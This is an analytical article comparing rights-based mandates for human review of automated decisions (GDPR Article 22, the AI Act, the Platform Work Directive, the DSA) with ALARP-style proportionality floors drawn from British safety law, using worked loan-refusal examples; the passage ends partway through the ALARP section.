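# Human Review of Automated Decisions: Rights-Based Mandates and Proportionality-Based Floors

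## Two ways to require human review

Human review of automated decisions means that a person checks, and can change, a computer system's decision about somebody. Banks, employers, insurers and benefit offices use such systems to grant or refuse applications. Legislators in many places have wanted to keep a person in the process, and they have two main ways of doing so. A rights-based mandate entitles the affected person to a human decision or a human review, which the organisation cannot refuse on grounds of cost. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, is broadly a rule of this type. A review floor is the minimum human review that an organisation must carry out, set by weighing risk against cost. It is modelled on the British safety rule that employers keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), under which they may refuse a precaution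 only if it would cost far more than it is worth.

Suppose a woman applies online for a loan of €5,000. The lender's scoring system rates her well below the cutoff and sends a refusal within seconds. Nobody at the lender has read her file. (In the vocabulary of the EU's AI Act the lender is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, as distinct from the provider that supplies it.)

Under a rights-based mandate, a loan applicant can ask for human review, and the lender must provide it. Article 18 of the EU's revised consumer credit directive, in the text from the Council of the EU (2023), applies wherever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. The applicant may obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, express her point of view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. A lender that rejects her application must also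 tell her that the assessment was automated and that she has a right to a human assessment. These provisions do not allow the lender to refuse a review because it would cost more than her business is worth. The right to a review does not include a right to the loan. Member states must apply the directive from 20 November 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2023), a financial regulation blog.

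Under a review floor the lender starts from a sum. It has to estimate what it would be worth to have a person read refusals like hers:

value of reviewing one refusal = chance that the refusal is wrong × chance that the reviewer corrects it × harm of a wrong refusal

In an invented example, one refusal in 100 is wrong among salaried applicants far below the cutoff, a reviewer would correct half of the wrong ones, and a wrong refusal costs the applicant €200. Reviewing one of these files is then worth €1. If a review costs €15 in staff time, the lender can probably leave the whole group unreviewed. Among self-employed applicants just under the cutoff, whose irregular income the system assesses poorly, one refusal in five is wrong and the harm is €2,000. A review is then worth €200, and the lender must carry it out whether or not anyone complains.

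The two rules would therefore provide human review to different people. The credit directive provides it to the applicant who asks, even if her refusal was almost certainly right, but not to the self-employed applicant who borrows elsewhere instead of asking. Some rights-based mandates go further and bar the decision unless a person takes part in it. The floor covers the self-employed applicant without her having to ask, but gives the salaried applicant no claim to review. It also leaves the initial estimates of error and harm to the lender.

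### When a person looks, and at which cases

Review can come before a refusal takes effect, afterwards, or only when the applicant asks. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, concentrates on the first of these. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) treats this stage as the most consequential because an operator can still prevent the harm.

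Specialists usually describe human review in terms of a loop. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the common version: a person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop watches and steps in on exceptions, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, think the metaphor obscures more than it reveals, and ask instead what would happen if the person did nothing. The person is a gate if no decision would come out, and a switch if the decision would go out anyway but the person could redirect it. An underwriter who must sign every refusal is a gate, while one who has an hour to veto refusals before the system emails them is a switch. The test considers only the person's position in the process, and Baum and Laux count a mandatory signature as a gate "however routine",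 so a lender can have a human gate on every loan without anyone scrutinizing the decisions.

They also draw the line between early and late review sensibly, by whether a person can step in before the decision takes effect, not by how much time has passed. Refusals held overnight for a batch check are still reviewed in time. A weekly audit comes too late for the people in it, because it can change only how the system treats later applicants. Review on request is harder to classify, because the refusal has gone out and the applicant may already have borrowed at a worse rate, but the reviewer can still reverse the refusal for her.

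Which cases a person reviews is a separate choice. It may be every case, a sample, or the cases that the system or some rule has flagged as doubtful. *V.A.2.b. Operational Compliance* (2015), part of the US Department of Housing and Urban Development's handbook for lenders in its mortgage insurance programme, is an example of sampling. It required lenders to review a random statistical sample of rejected applications every month, within 90 days of the end of the month in which they decided them. Lenders had to check that the reasons for rejection were valid, that someone sufficiently senior had agreed, and that no civil rights violation had occurred. If they noticed possible discrimination, they had to correct their operations. The passage does not require them to reopen the application.

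Sampling takes little reviewer time, but the EDPS warns that people outside the sample may suffer errors that nobody notices, and people inside it may get attention only after the harm. Sampling can also be done before decisions take effect, so the EDPS seems to go too far in regarding it as retrospective by nature. A lender could hold back a random tenth of its refusals and read them before sending them, though this would not help applicants in the other nine tenths. Flagging directs reviewers to the cases where errors are most likely, provided that the system can identify doubtful cases, and the EDPS warns that systems often cannot reliably assess their own limits.

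These choices affect whether a rule like Article 22 applies, because it covers only solely automated decisions, meaning those without meaningful human involvement. Britain has its own version of the rule, and its data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has published draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM). The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) gives automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision significant enough to need protection. Under the guidance, ad hoc spot checks are not meaningful involvement, because some decisions go unchecked. The rule also applies if a bank's staff look at a case only when the customer challenges the outcome. On that reading, a lender that reviews only a sample of its refusals is still making solely automated decisions about everyone outside the sample.

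### Whether the reviewer is really reviewing

Requiring a person to be present is easier than requiring them to pay attention. Token review is review in which a person is formally present but has no real chance, time or authority to change the outcome. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives an example from recruitment. A hiring tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to look at all the scores, but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button each time. The green candidates in the same batch may well have had a proper review, so asking only whether an organisation employs reviewers is not enough.

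Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, can affect even a reviewer with enough time and full authority. An underwriter who sees a confident "refuse" at the top of a file reads the rest in that light and may stop looking for anything that contradicts it. The EDPS argues that if someone accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect still automated. Reviewers could instead record their own judgement before they see the machine's. The EDPS suggests this for tasks that are not urgent, and so does *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on the use of generative models to build and test software. But this takes about as long as deciding the case from scratch, and the lender bought the system to avoid that work.

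The catch rate is the share of the system's errors that a reviewer notices and corrects. If the system wrongly refuses 50 applicants and reviewers reverse 20 of those refusals, the catch rate is 40%. A lender cannot calculate this from its records, because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. It can instead plant errors, such as a misread salary, in files whose correct outcome it knows, and count how many the reviewers find. The EDPS describes a similar technique in X-ray security screening, where the equipment shows screeners fictional threats at unpredictable intervals. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* uses the catch rate on planted faults as an indicator of competence and vigilance. It also offers a cruder test, that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing. A reviewer who overturned every refusal would have a catch rate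 of 100% but would also approve many loans that the borrowers could not repay, so the lender must also count the correct decisions that reviewers overturn.

Requiring review can also leave people worse off than a lighter or different requirement would. A lender that has to read every refusal might spend forty seconds on each, including the doubtful ones. The EDPS also warns against relying on reviewers to catch a defective system's errors, since organisations may then put off testing it properly.

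### Why organisations want fewer reviewers

The ICO remarks that automated recruitment tools are "explicitly designed to reduce human labour", and much the same is true of automated lending. Suppose that an underwriter who costs €30 an hour spends twelve minutes reviewing a file. The review costs €6, and that stays roughly the same because people do not read files much faster than they used to. The cost of the automated decision does fall. If it drops from €4 to 4 cents, the underwriter's share of the cost of a reviewed decision rises from 60% to more than 99%, so almost all further savings have to come from human review.

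Competition adds to the pressure to cut review. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) lists among automation's benefits that it helps smaller firms expand and lowers barriers to entry, which can lead to more competitive offers. A reasonable inference is that a new lender with no underwriters can charge a little less than an established lender that employs fifty, or answer in seconds instead of two days. The established lender would then lose customers until it cut review too, even if it sincerely believed review was worth having. The pressure will depend on the product, because six euros is trivial on a mortgage but could eliminate the margin on a €100 purchase in instalments.

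A lender has some financial reason to keep reviewers, since a wrong refusal turns away a customer who would have paid interest. But the lender loses only its margin, while the applicant may lose much more. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, lists this as one of the field's market failures, because the delay, stress and unfairness caused by wrong automated decisions often fall on individuals rather than on the organisations that deploy the systems. Without a requirement, a lender will probably provide less review than its applicants would want.

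Public agencies have no competitors, but they do have budgets and backlogs, and people who depend on a benefit cannot go to another provider. The ICO cites an estimate by the Department for Work and Pensions, the British welfare ministry, that algorithms for detecting fraud in Universal Credit, a state benefit, could save £1.6 billion by 2030–31. The savings would come from detecting fraud, not from reviewers' salaries, but a ministry counting on them may be impatient with anything that slows the system down.

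At least in finance, human involvement in automated decisions is still common, so much of it could be lost. Bank of England figures for 2024, which the ICO also cites, show that 75% of UK financial firms used AI and that 55% of their AI applications involved automated decision-making, but only 2% of the automated uses were fully autonomous. The figures are two years old and do not measure how much the people involved did.

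An organisation can also lose meaningful review without cutting its reviewers. If a lender's applications triple while its underwriting team stays the same size, the time available for each file falls by two thirds. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review of AI output becomes nominal once volume persistently exceeds capacity, under three conditions: reviewers or deployers are blamed for errors, review capacity grows slowly, and outsiders can easily submit more material. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar problem with AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own and act faster than their overseers can follow. Repeated requests for approval tire the overseers until they approve by reflex.

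### What the choice of rule turns on

A legal duty to provide human review can keep a lender that pays for reviewers from being at a disadvantage, since its rivals have to pay too. This works only as long as regulators enforce the duty and lawmakers leave it in place. It is unclear which kind of rule better withstands pressure to remove reviewers. Under a rights-based mandate, a lender can't use cost to justify removing them. That may keep reviewers in place, or it may lead the lender to look for other ways out, such as claiming that the decision was never solely automated or campaigning to change the law. A review floor openly takes cost into account. This may make it easier for organisations to accept and lawmakers slower to repeal it, but the required amount of review could also shrink every time a lender reports a more accurate system.

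Each rule can also produce token or perverse review. A mandate covers hopeless applications as well as doubtful ones, so it could leave reviewers very little time for each. The danger with a floor is a cycle in which reviewers with too little time catch few errors, the low catch rate makes review look like poor value, and the lender uses that result to cut review again. In the calculation for self-employed applicants, if the catch rate falls from one half to one in 200, the value of a review falls from €200 to €2, below its €15 cost.

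Legal texts and disputes can show what an organisation is formally required to do and whether it may cite cost as a defence. Formal models can show the assumptions under which competition leads organisations to abandon review, and experiments can show how often reviewers catch errors under controlled conditions. Enforcement cases can show what regulators find when they investigate token review, while field evidence can show how review performs in real offices when risk determines who gets it. The record of amendments can show which rules lawmakers have weakened, though not always why.

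## What the rights-based rules require

Article 22 of the GDPR does not let a lender refuse someone a human review because it would be expensive, but it does let the lender choose between two ways of complying, one of which needs far fewer reviewers. Among the EU's other rules on human review, the AI Act ties the amount of oversight to the risk, while the directive on platform work reserves some decisions for people without exception.

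### The right, the exceptions and the safeguards

Article 22(1) of the GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives people a right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a loan is significant enough, unlike recommending a film. The provision is worded as a right that someone has to invoke, but the EU's data protection regulators treat it as a general prohibition. *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), from the Article 29 Working Party, then the regulators' joint body, sets out this view. Under that reading, a lender has to check whether it may automate refusals before anyone complains. Britain has replaced its version of the article with Articles 22A to 22D, according to EdLaw's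 *Automated individual decision-making*.

Paragraph 2 lifts the prohibition if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. Under paragraph 3, an organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Even under an exception, paragraph 4 allows a system to use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

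Paragraph 3 does not cover decisions that a law authorises. Those need only the safeguards in that law. Ireland's Data Protection Commission writes in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* that these safeguards "may include" human intervention, though a recital (a non-binding explanatory note in the GDPR) lists it as a safeguard in every case. Someone who loses a benefit through an automated decision under a statute may therefore have a weaker claim to human intervention than someone refused a loan by a computer. That is hard to justify, since the benefit claimant cannot go elsewhere.

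### Two ways to comply, and where cost comes in

An organisation can involve a person in each decision, so that the decision is not solely automated and Article 22 does not apply, or it can automate under an exception and review only the decisions that people contest. The second option takes far less staff time. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 applications a month and each review takes €6 of an underwriter's time. Reviewing every refusal costs €6,000 a month. If 3% of the refused applicants ask for a review (an invented figure), reviewing on request costs €180. Article 22 does not oblige the lender to review every refusal if it qualifies for an exception. The lender also has a financial reason to keep requests low, for instance by mentioning the right to review somewhere inconspicuous.

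Cost has some influence on whether the lender qualifies. The Article 29 Working Party read "necessary" narrowly, holding that automation isn't necessary for a contract if an effective and less intrusive method would do. But in one example it accepted that an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one job might need a fully automated sift to get to a shortlist. This is an argument about practicability, but it comes close to one about cost, because the employer could presumably hire enough people to read all the applications.

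Organisations have much less scope to cite cost once someone contests a decision. Article 12 of the GDPR requires them to act on such requests free of charge, normally within a month. They may charge a fee or refuse only if a request is manifestly unfounded or excessive, for example because the person keeps repeating it. An ordinary request does not become unfounded or excessive because it is expensive to answer. The claim that Article 22 requires review regardless of cost is therefore right about individual requests but wrong about the total amount of review, which under the cheaper arrangement depends on how many people ask.

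### What regulators count as meaningful

A lender that involves an underwriter in every decision must still show that the involvement is "meaningful", a word that does not appear in Article 22. Under the usual test, which comes from the Article 29 Working Party, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply the system's output without any real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. The Working Party set much the same standard for reviewers of contested decisions, and added that they should consider any further information the person supplies.

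In more detailed guidance from July 2025, the Dutch data protection authority asks human assessors to consider all relevant factors, including ones outside the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). An underwriter who sees only the score and the six fields behind it would probably fail this test, because she can disagree with the system but has no information beyond its inputs. She would also need something like bank statements or a note from the applicant explaining a gap in earnings.

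These criteria concern the reviewer's powers and what she looks at. The Working Party did not set a minimum time per file or a minimum catch rate, so a lender could meet much of the test on paper by giving a trained, senior underwriter access to all the information but only forty seconds to read it. Courts have added little detail, although Baum and Laux note that the EU's Court of Justice has held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. The Dutch authority's earlier draft, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), quoted a complaint about "scarce precedents" and referred to the AI Act for further clarification.

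Many organisations let the system choose which files people see. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advised that officials may, without specific legislation, use automated risk selection to carry out or supervise public rules, on two conditions. They must investigate and address the risk of discrimination beforehand and reassess it periodically, and a person must then assess, with meaningful intervention, whether the selected case should have consequences. These conditions seem adequate for a fraud check, because the people the system passes over are not harmed.

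In recruitment, the harm falls on applicants who are rejected. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical arrangement in which software extracts data from CVs, scores and ranks the applicants, and draws up a shortlist, while the final decision "remains with HR professionals". If those professionals read only the shortlist, nobody has reviewed the applicants left off it. Those applicants' rejections look solely automated, and the employer would need an exception for them, however carefully its staff consider the shortlisted applicants.

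### The AI Act as a hybrid

The AI Act's human oversight rules impose duties on the providers and deployers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including those used in hiring, credit scoring and education. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use (European Commission, *Article 14*). Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider may build measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

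Article 14(4) then lists what the system must enable an overseer to do, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". The overseer should be able to interpret the system's output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, and understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to notice when it malfunctions. She must also be able to disregard or reverse the output in any particular situation, and to stop the system. For a lender, this might mean a screen that shows which facts lowered an applicant's score, with a control beside it for overturning the refusal.

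Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The next paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 26* preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. The lender can therefore largely decide how many overseers to assign, unless the provider's instructions specify the number.

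None of these provisions requires a person to look at each decision, which Baum and Laux treat as the main difference between the two laws. They read Article 22 of the GDPR as most naturally requiring a "gate", meaning that no decision is made without a person, and Article 14 of the AI Act as requiring a "switch", meaning a person who is prepared and able to step in. They argue that a good switch may protect people better than a gate, since a person who approves decisions without examining them can satisfy the wording of Article 22.

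This is a little unfair to Article 22, because regulators have read it as requiring meaningful human involvement. The contrast is also less clear in practice, because Article 14(4) expressly covers systems that only make recommendations to a human decision-maker. In many high-risk uses, the overseer will therefore also be the person who has to act for the process to run. Baum and Laux allow for this, but they warn that someone in that position may lack the distance to oversee the process.

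The Act is best understood as a hybrid of a mandate and a review floor. Oversight is compulsory. A lender cannot decide that its high-risk scoring system isn't worth overseeing, and Article 26(2) contains no exception for overseers who would be expensive to train. But the amount of oversight required increases with the risk, as it would under a floor. The Act only partly resembles ALARP, because Article 14(3) mentions risk, autonomy and context but not cost. The word "proportionate" in Article 14(4) may allow cost to be considered, and Article 9, on acceptable risk, raises the same question. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* treats proportionality as one of the principles behind the Act's controls generally, and proposes criteria for matching human oversight to the severity and uncertainty of the risk.

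The Act also differs from Article 22 in what it gives the affected person. Deployers must tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system, and Article 86 provides a right to an explanation, as Punzi and colleagues point out. Neither provision gives a right to a review, so a refused applicant who wants one still needs the GDPR or a sectoral law such as the consumer credit directive. The laws often apply together. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists recruitment agents, programs that screen and rank candidates and draft the rejection emails, as subject to both Article 22 and the full set of high-risk duties.

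The Act's approach is flexible except on biometric identification. Under Article 14(5), a deployer of a remote biometric identification system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police and border agencies are among the most likely users of such systems, so the exception could remove a large part of the rule. Article 26(10) is narrower but has no such exception. When police use a system to identify someone from recorded material after the event, they may not make a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on its output.

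### How much oversight is enough, and from when

No rule tells a lender how many overseers "commensurate" implies. Nannini and colleagues report that the technical standard meant to spell out Article 14 was still a working draft in April 2026. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive empirical evaluations of whether oversight works. A checklist would record that the lender had appointed an overseer, whereas an evaluation could show whether she notices wrong refusals. Current practice seems closer to the checklist. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, finds in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that compliance teams asked about Article 26(2) tend to "point to an organizational chart" and assume that this is enough.

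The duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment and credit assessment. For AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices, the start date is now 2 August 2028.

The amending regulation, on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, also exempts high-risk systems that are on the market or in use before the relevant date from the Act's high-risk duties, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private lender that installed a scoring system in November 2027 and left its design alone could therefore remain exempt from Articles 14 and 26 indefinitely, though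 it would still have to comply with Article 22 of the GDPR.

### Platform work: a person must decide

Directive (EU) 2024/2831 covers companies that organise work through automated systems, such as ride-hailing and delivery apps. Under Article 10(5), any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision of equivalent detriment, "shall be taken by a human being" (EUR-Lex). Unlike the GDPR, the article makes no exception for consent or contractual necessity. It also does not mention proportionality.

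Suppose a delivery app's fraud detection flags a courier whose recorded journeys look impossibly fast. Under the GDPR, the platform might argue that automatic suspension is necessary for its contract with the courier, suspend the account at once, and review the case only if the courier objects. Under Article 10(5), a person must make the decision to suspend, and the courier, who earns by the day, can keep working until then. The platform's review costs therefore depend on how many accounts it wants to suspend rather than how many couriers complain.

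Article 10(2) of the directive also requires platforms to have "sufficient human resources" to oversee automated decisions and evaluate their impact. The people who do this must have the competence, training and authority to override the system, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing their job. Neither Article 22 of the GDPR nor Article 26(2) of the AI Act contains such a protection. Of the provisions in these laws, this protection is probably the most directly relevant to pressure to remove reviewers, but it covers retaliation against individual overseers and would not obviously prevent general redundancies.

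The requirements on competence and protection apply to staff who oversee and evaluate, but Article 10(5) requires only that a human take the suspension decision. A platform could argue that an untrained clerk who approves 300 suspensions an hour meets this requirement. A court might well reject that argument, but the text doesn't settle the matter.

Article 11 provides a second check by letting workers obtain an explanation of any decision that an automated system takes or supports. For serious decisions, such as suspension or refusal of pay, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. Workers can then request a review, and the platform must give a substantiated written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed their rights, the platform must correct it or, where that isn't possible, pay compensation. Because Article 11 covers decisions that a system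 only supports, a platform cannot avoid it by having a person nominally make the decision. Although the article is headed "Human review", its paragraph on reviews does not expressly require a person to carry them out. The article also excludes workers who count as business users under an earlier EU regulation on online platforms.

Fines for breaching these articles can reach the GDPR's maximum of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The deadline for member states to put the directive into national law passed on 2 December 2026. However, a directive binds governments and does not by itself impose duties on companies. A courier in a country that missed the deadline therefore cannot normally enforce Article 10(5) against a private platform until the country legislates.

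### Content moderation: supervision of what?

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, lets users complain to a platform about moderation decisions, such as the removal of a post or the closure of an account. The first decision may be fully automated. Article 20(6), in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires suitably qualified staff to supervise the platform's decision on the complaint, which may not be made "solely on the basis of automated means". Article 22 of the GDPR may also apply if the decision affects the user significantly, because complaint systems can involve personal data. The EDPB (2025), the regulators' current joint body, recognises this use of personal data in its guidelines on how the two laws interact.

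Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue in *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that a person does not have to look at every complaint, although that is the natural reading. They point out that "supervision" can mean something more general than examining each case, and that the accompanying recital makes complaint-handling systems, not complaints, subject to human review. They also think individual review would work badly, because overworked moderators would confirm what the software had decided. They would prefer to have a smaller, better-paid staff study representative samples and improve the system, with individual human review for serious cases such as the loss of an account.

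Their textual argument is weaker than their practical one. Article 20(6) applies both conditions to "the decisions", meaning the reasoned decisions the platform sends to complainants. If no person has seen a complaint, it is hard to say the platform decided it other than by automated means, and a recital cannot override the article.

The practical argument depends partly on volume. Griffin and Stallman cite YouTube's removal of 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments in three months, but Article 20(6) concerns only the removals that users challenge. If users complained about one removed comment in 1,000 (again an invented rate), there would be about 1.16 million complaints. At a minute each, they would take some 19,000 hours, or about 40 full-time staff over the three months. At ten minutes each, they would take about 400 staff. Facebook alone has 15,000 moderators, by Griffin and Stallman's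 own figure, so individual review looks feasible for the largest platforms unless complaints are much more common. Griffin and Stallman may still be right that it isn't the best use of reviewers' time. If courts accepted their interpretation, Article 20(6) would work much like a review floor, with most of the reviewers' time going to the cases that matter most.

The table compares the rules as they stood in early December 2026.

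| Rule | Trigger | Whose case a person reviews | Whether cost counts | How an organisation might avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Everyone's, if a person takes part in each decision; otherwise those who ask, where the organisation relies on contract or consent | Not a ground for refusing an ordinary request, but volume can help to show that automation is "necessary" | Add a nominal reviewer, or automate under an exception and make review hard to request |
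| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26(2) | Use of a high-risk system, from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Nobody's in particular; overseers must be able to intervene | Not mentioned, but oversight varies with risk and "proportionate" may let cost in | Keep using an older system without significant design changes, or appoint overseers on paper |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | A match from a remote biometric identification system, from 2 December 2027 | Anyone the deployer would act on; two people check the match | Possibly, through the exception for disproportionate checks | Rely on that exception in policing, migration, border control or asylum |
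| Platform Work Directive, Article 10(5) | Restriction, suspension or termination of an account or contract, or equivalent detriment | Every affected worker's | No | Have a clerk approve suspensions unread, or send a worker fewer jobs without formally restricting the account |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | A decision that an automated system takes or supports | Workers who ask | No | Automate the written reply, or treat workers as business users |
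| DSA, Article 20(6) | A complaint about a moderation decision | Every complainant's; only a sample and the serious cases on Griffin and Stallman's interpretation | Not mentioned, though their interpretation would let platforms ration review | Supervise the complaint system without looking at individual complaints |

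## How proportionality sets a review floor

The AI Act ties the amount of human oversight to the risk, but it gives lenders no method for working out how much oversight a given risk requires. British safety law has had a method for such questions since 1949. That method developed around coal mines, chemical plants and oil platforms, so it needs some adaptation to set a review floor for loan refusals.

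### A coal mine and the burden of proof

The method comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a claim over the death of a miner when part of an underground roadway collapsed. The law required certain precautions so far as was "reasonably practicable", which Lord Justice Asquith, in the Court of Appeal, held was narrower than "physically possible". The mine's owner had to weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble", and could leave out a precaution only by showing that the sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the risk. Asquith added that the owner must make this comparison before the accident, a line that Bampton (2025) also quotes in *ALARP*. Under such a rule, a lender that omitted human review because of its cost would need to have made the comparison before anyone complained.

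The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 extended the test to employers generally, who must protect their workers, and other people whom their work affects, "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the Act, treats that phrase and ALARP as interchangeable except in formal legal documents. In *Austin Rover Group Ltd v Her Majesty's Inspector of Factories* (1990), the House of Lords confirmed that what is reasonably practicable under the Act depends on the likelihood of harm as well as the cost of eliminating the risk.

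Section 40 of the Act puts the burden of proof on the duty-holder, usually the employer. As the solicitor Kevin Bridges explained in SHP's *SHE 12* (2012), the prosecution must first prove that the employer exposed someone to a risk. The employer must then prove that it did everything reasonably practicable to avoid that risk. Defence lawyers have looked for ways round this burden, and Mooney (2010), in *Regulatory Newsletter*, discusses how to attack it. HSE can seek unlimited fines and up to two years in prison, and its prosecutions led to more than 300 convictions in 2024/25.

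For human review, who bears the burden of proof may matter more than the exact test. A lender rarely knows how many of its refusals were wrong. This ignorance would protect the lender if a regulator had to prove that review was worth its cost, but would count against it under a rule like section 40, which would put the burden on the lender.

Not all judges have accepted the gross disproportion test. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality* reports that Lord Mance called it "an unjustified gloss" in the Supreme Court case *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011). The article adds that *Edwards* was a personal injury claim, not a prosecution, and predates the 1974 Act. HSE still applies the test. If the courts sided with Lord Mance, an employer could probably refuse a precaution once its cost clearly exceeded its benefit, and a review floor based on this model would be lower.

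### Three bands of risk

HSE does not leave every risk to the weighing of costs and benefits. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001, sorts risks into three bands by the chance that an activity will kill a given person in a year:

- A risk above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, is unacceptable. The activity must change or stop whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it.
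- A risk below 1 in a million, for either group, is broadly acceptable. HSE would not usually ask for anything more.
- A risk in between is tolerable, provided that the employer has reduced it as low as reasonably practicable.

HSE describes these figures as guidelines and says that the upper limits "rarely bite". The death rate in construction in 1999/2000 was about 1 in 21,000, well inside the tolerable band. Most of the argument about ALARP concerns risks in that band. Even in the lowest band, an employer still has a legal duty to take reasonably practicable precautions, although inspectors may choose not to pursue the matter. HSE (2025) is reviewing its inspectors' 2001 guidelines but does not intend to change the principles behind the bands.

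The upper limit on risk means that ALARP is not purely a matter of cost. HSE bases the limit on the idea that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. This right caps the risk a person can face, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR gives a right to a procedure. A review floor could include a similar limit. For instance, a regulator might decide that no group of applicants may face a wrongful refusal rate above 5% (an invented figure), however much it costs to bring the rate down. A lender over the limit would have to review more files, improve its system or stop automating decisions about that group.

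### Putting a price on a precaution

Most decisions inside the tolerable band need little arithmetic. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* says that spending £1 million to prevent five bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, while spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously not. HSE expects formal cost-benefit analysis mainly when the answer is less clear and either the hazard is high or the technology is new.

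The analysis needs a value of preventing a fatality, for which HSE used about £1 million in 2001. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, now puts the cost to society of a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. Of this, £1,694,000 is the human cost, and the rest is made up of costs such as lost output, healthcare and legal expenses. HSE explained the 2001 figure as meaning that an average person would pay about £10 to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, and neither figure puts a price on any particular person's life.

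The analyst then compares the cost of the precaution with its benefit, but gives the benefit extra weight. According to UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a pipeline industry document that summarises HSE's view, a measure is not worth doing if its cost divided by its benefit exceeds the disproportion factor. HSE has no formula for the factor and says the courts have given no authoritative guidance on it. Its nuclear inspectors started from figures that HSE had submitted to the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear plant: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for major chemical sites and since withdrawn, assumed a minimum of 1, because anything lower would be a bias against safety. It also allowed inspectors to raise the factor if there were hospitals or large numbers of children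 or elderly people nearby.

Suppose a barrier would last 20 years and reduce each of ten workers' annual risk of death by 1 in 10,000. It would prevent 0.02 deaths on average, worth about £45,000 without discounting future benefits. In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the employer could refuse to install the barrier if it cost £50,000. With a factor of 3, the employer could refuse only if it cost more than about £136,000. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2020) sets out a method for such calculations for pipeline operators, including a section on deriving the value of preventing a fatality.

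HSE also restricts what an employer may count as a cost. The employer must leave out the extra expense of a deluxe version when a standard one would do, and must subtract any direct savings from the measure. It may not argue that it cannot afford the measure. HSE's reason is that employers should face "a level playing field". Under the same rule, a lender with thin margins could not use them to justify having fewer reviewers than its rivals.

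An employer's own accounts understate the harm of a fatal injury. By HSE's current figure, a fatal injury costs society £2,264,000, of which the employer bears £111,200, or about 5%. An employer that counted only its own losses would install very few barriers. A lender's accounts understate the harm of wrongful refusals in the same way.

### Precautions that a calculation cannot remove

In practice, most ALARP decisions never reach a cost-benefit calculation weighted towards safety, because HSE compares the employer's precautions with relevant good practice, meaning the standards it has recognised as satisfying the law in a particular kind of case. Many come from its own codes and guidance, others from standards bodies and trade associations, and a few are unwritten but well established in an industry.

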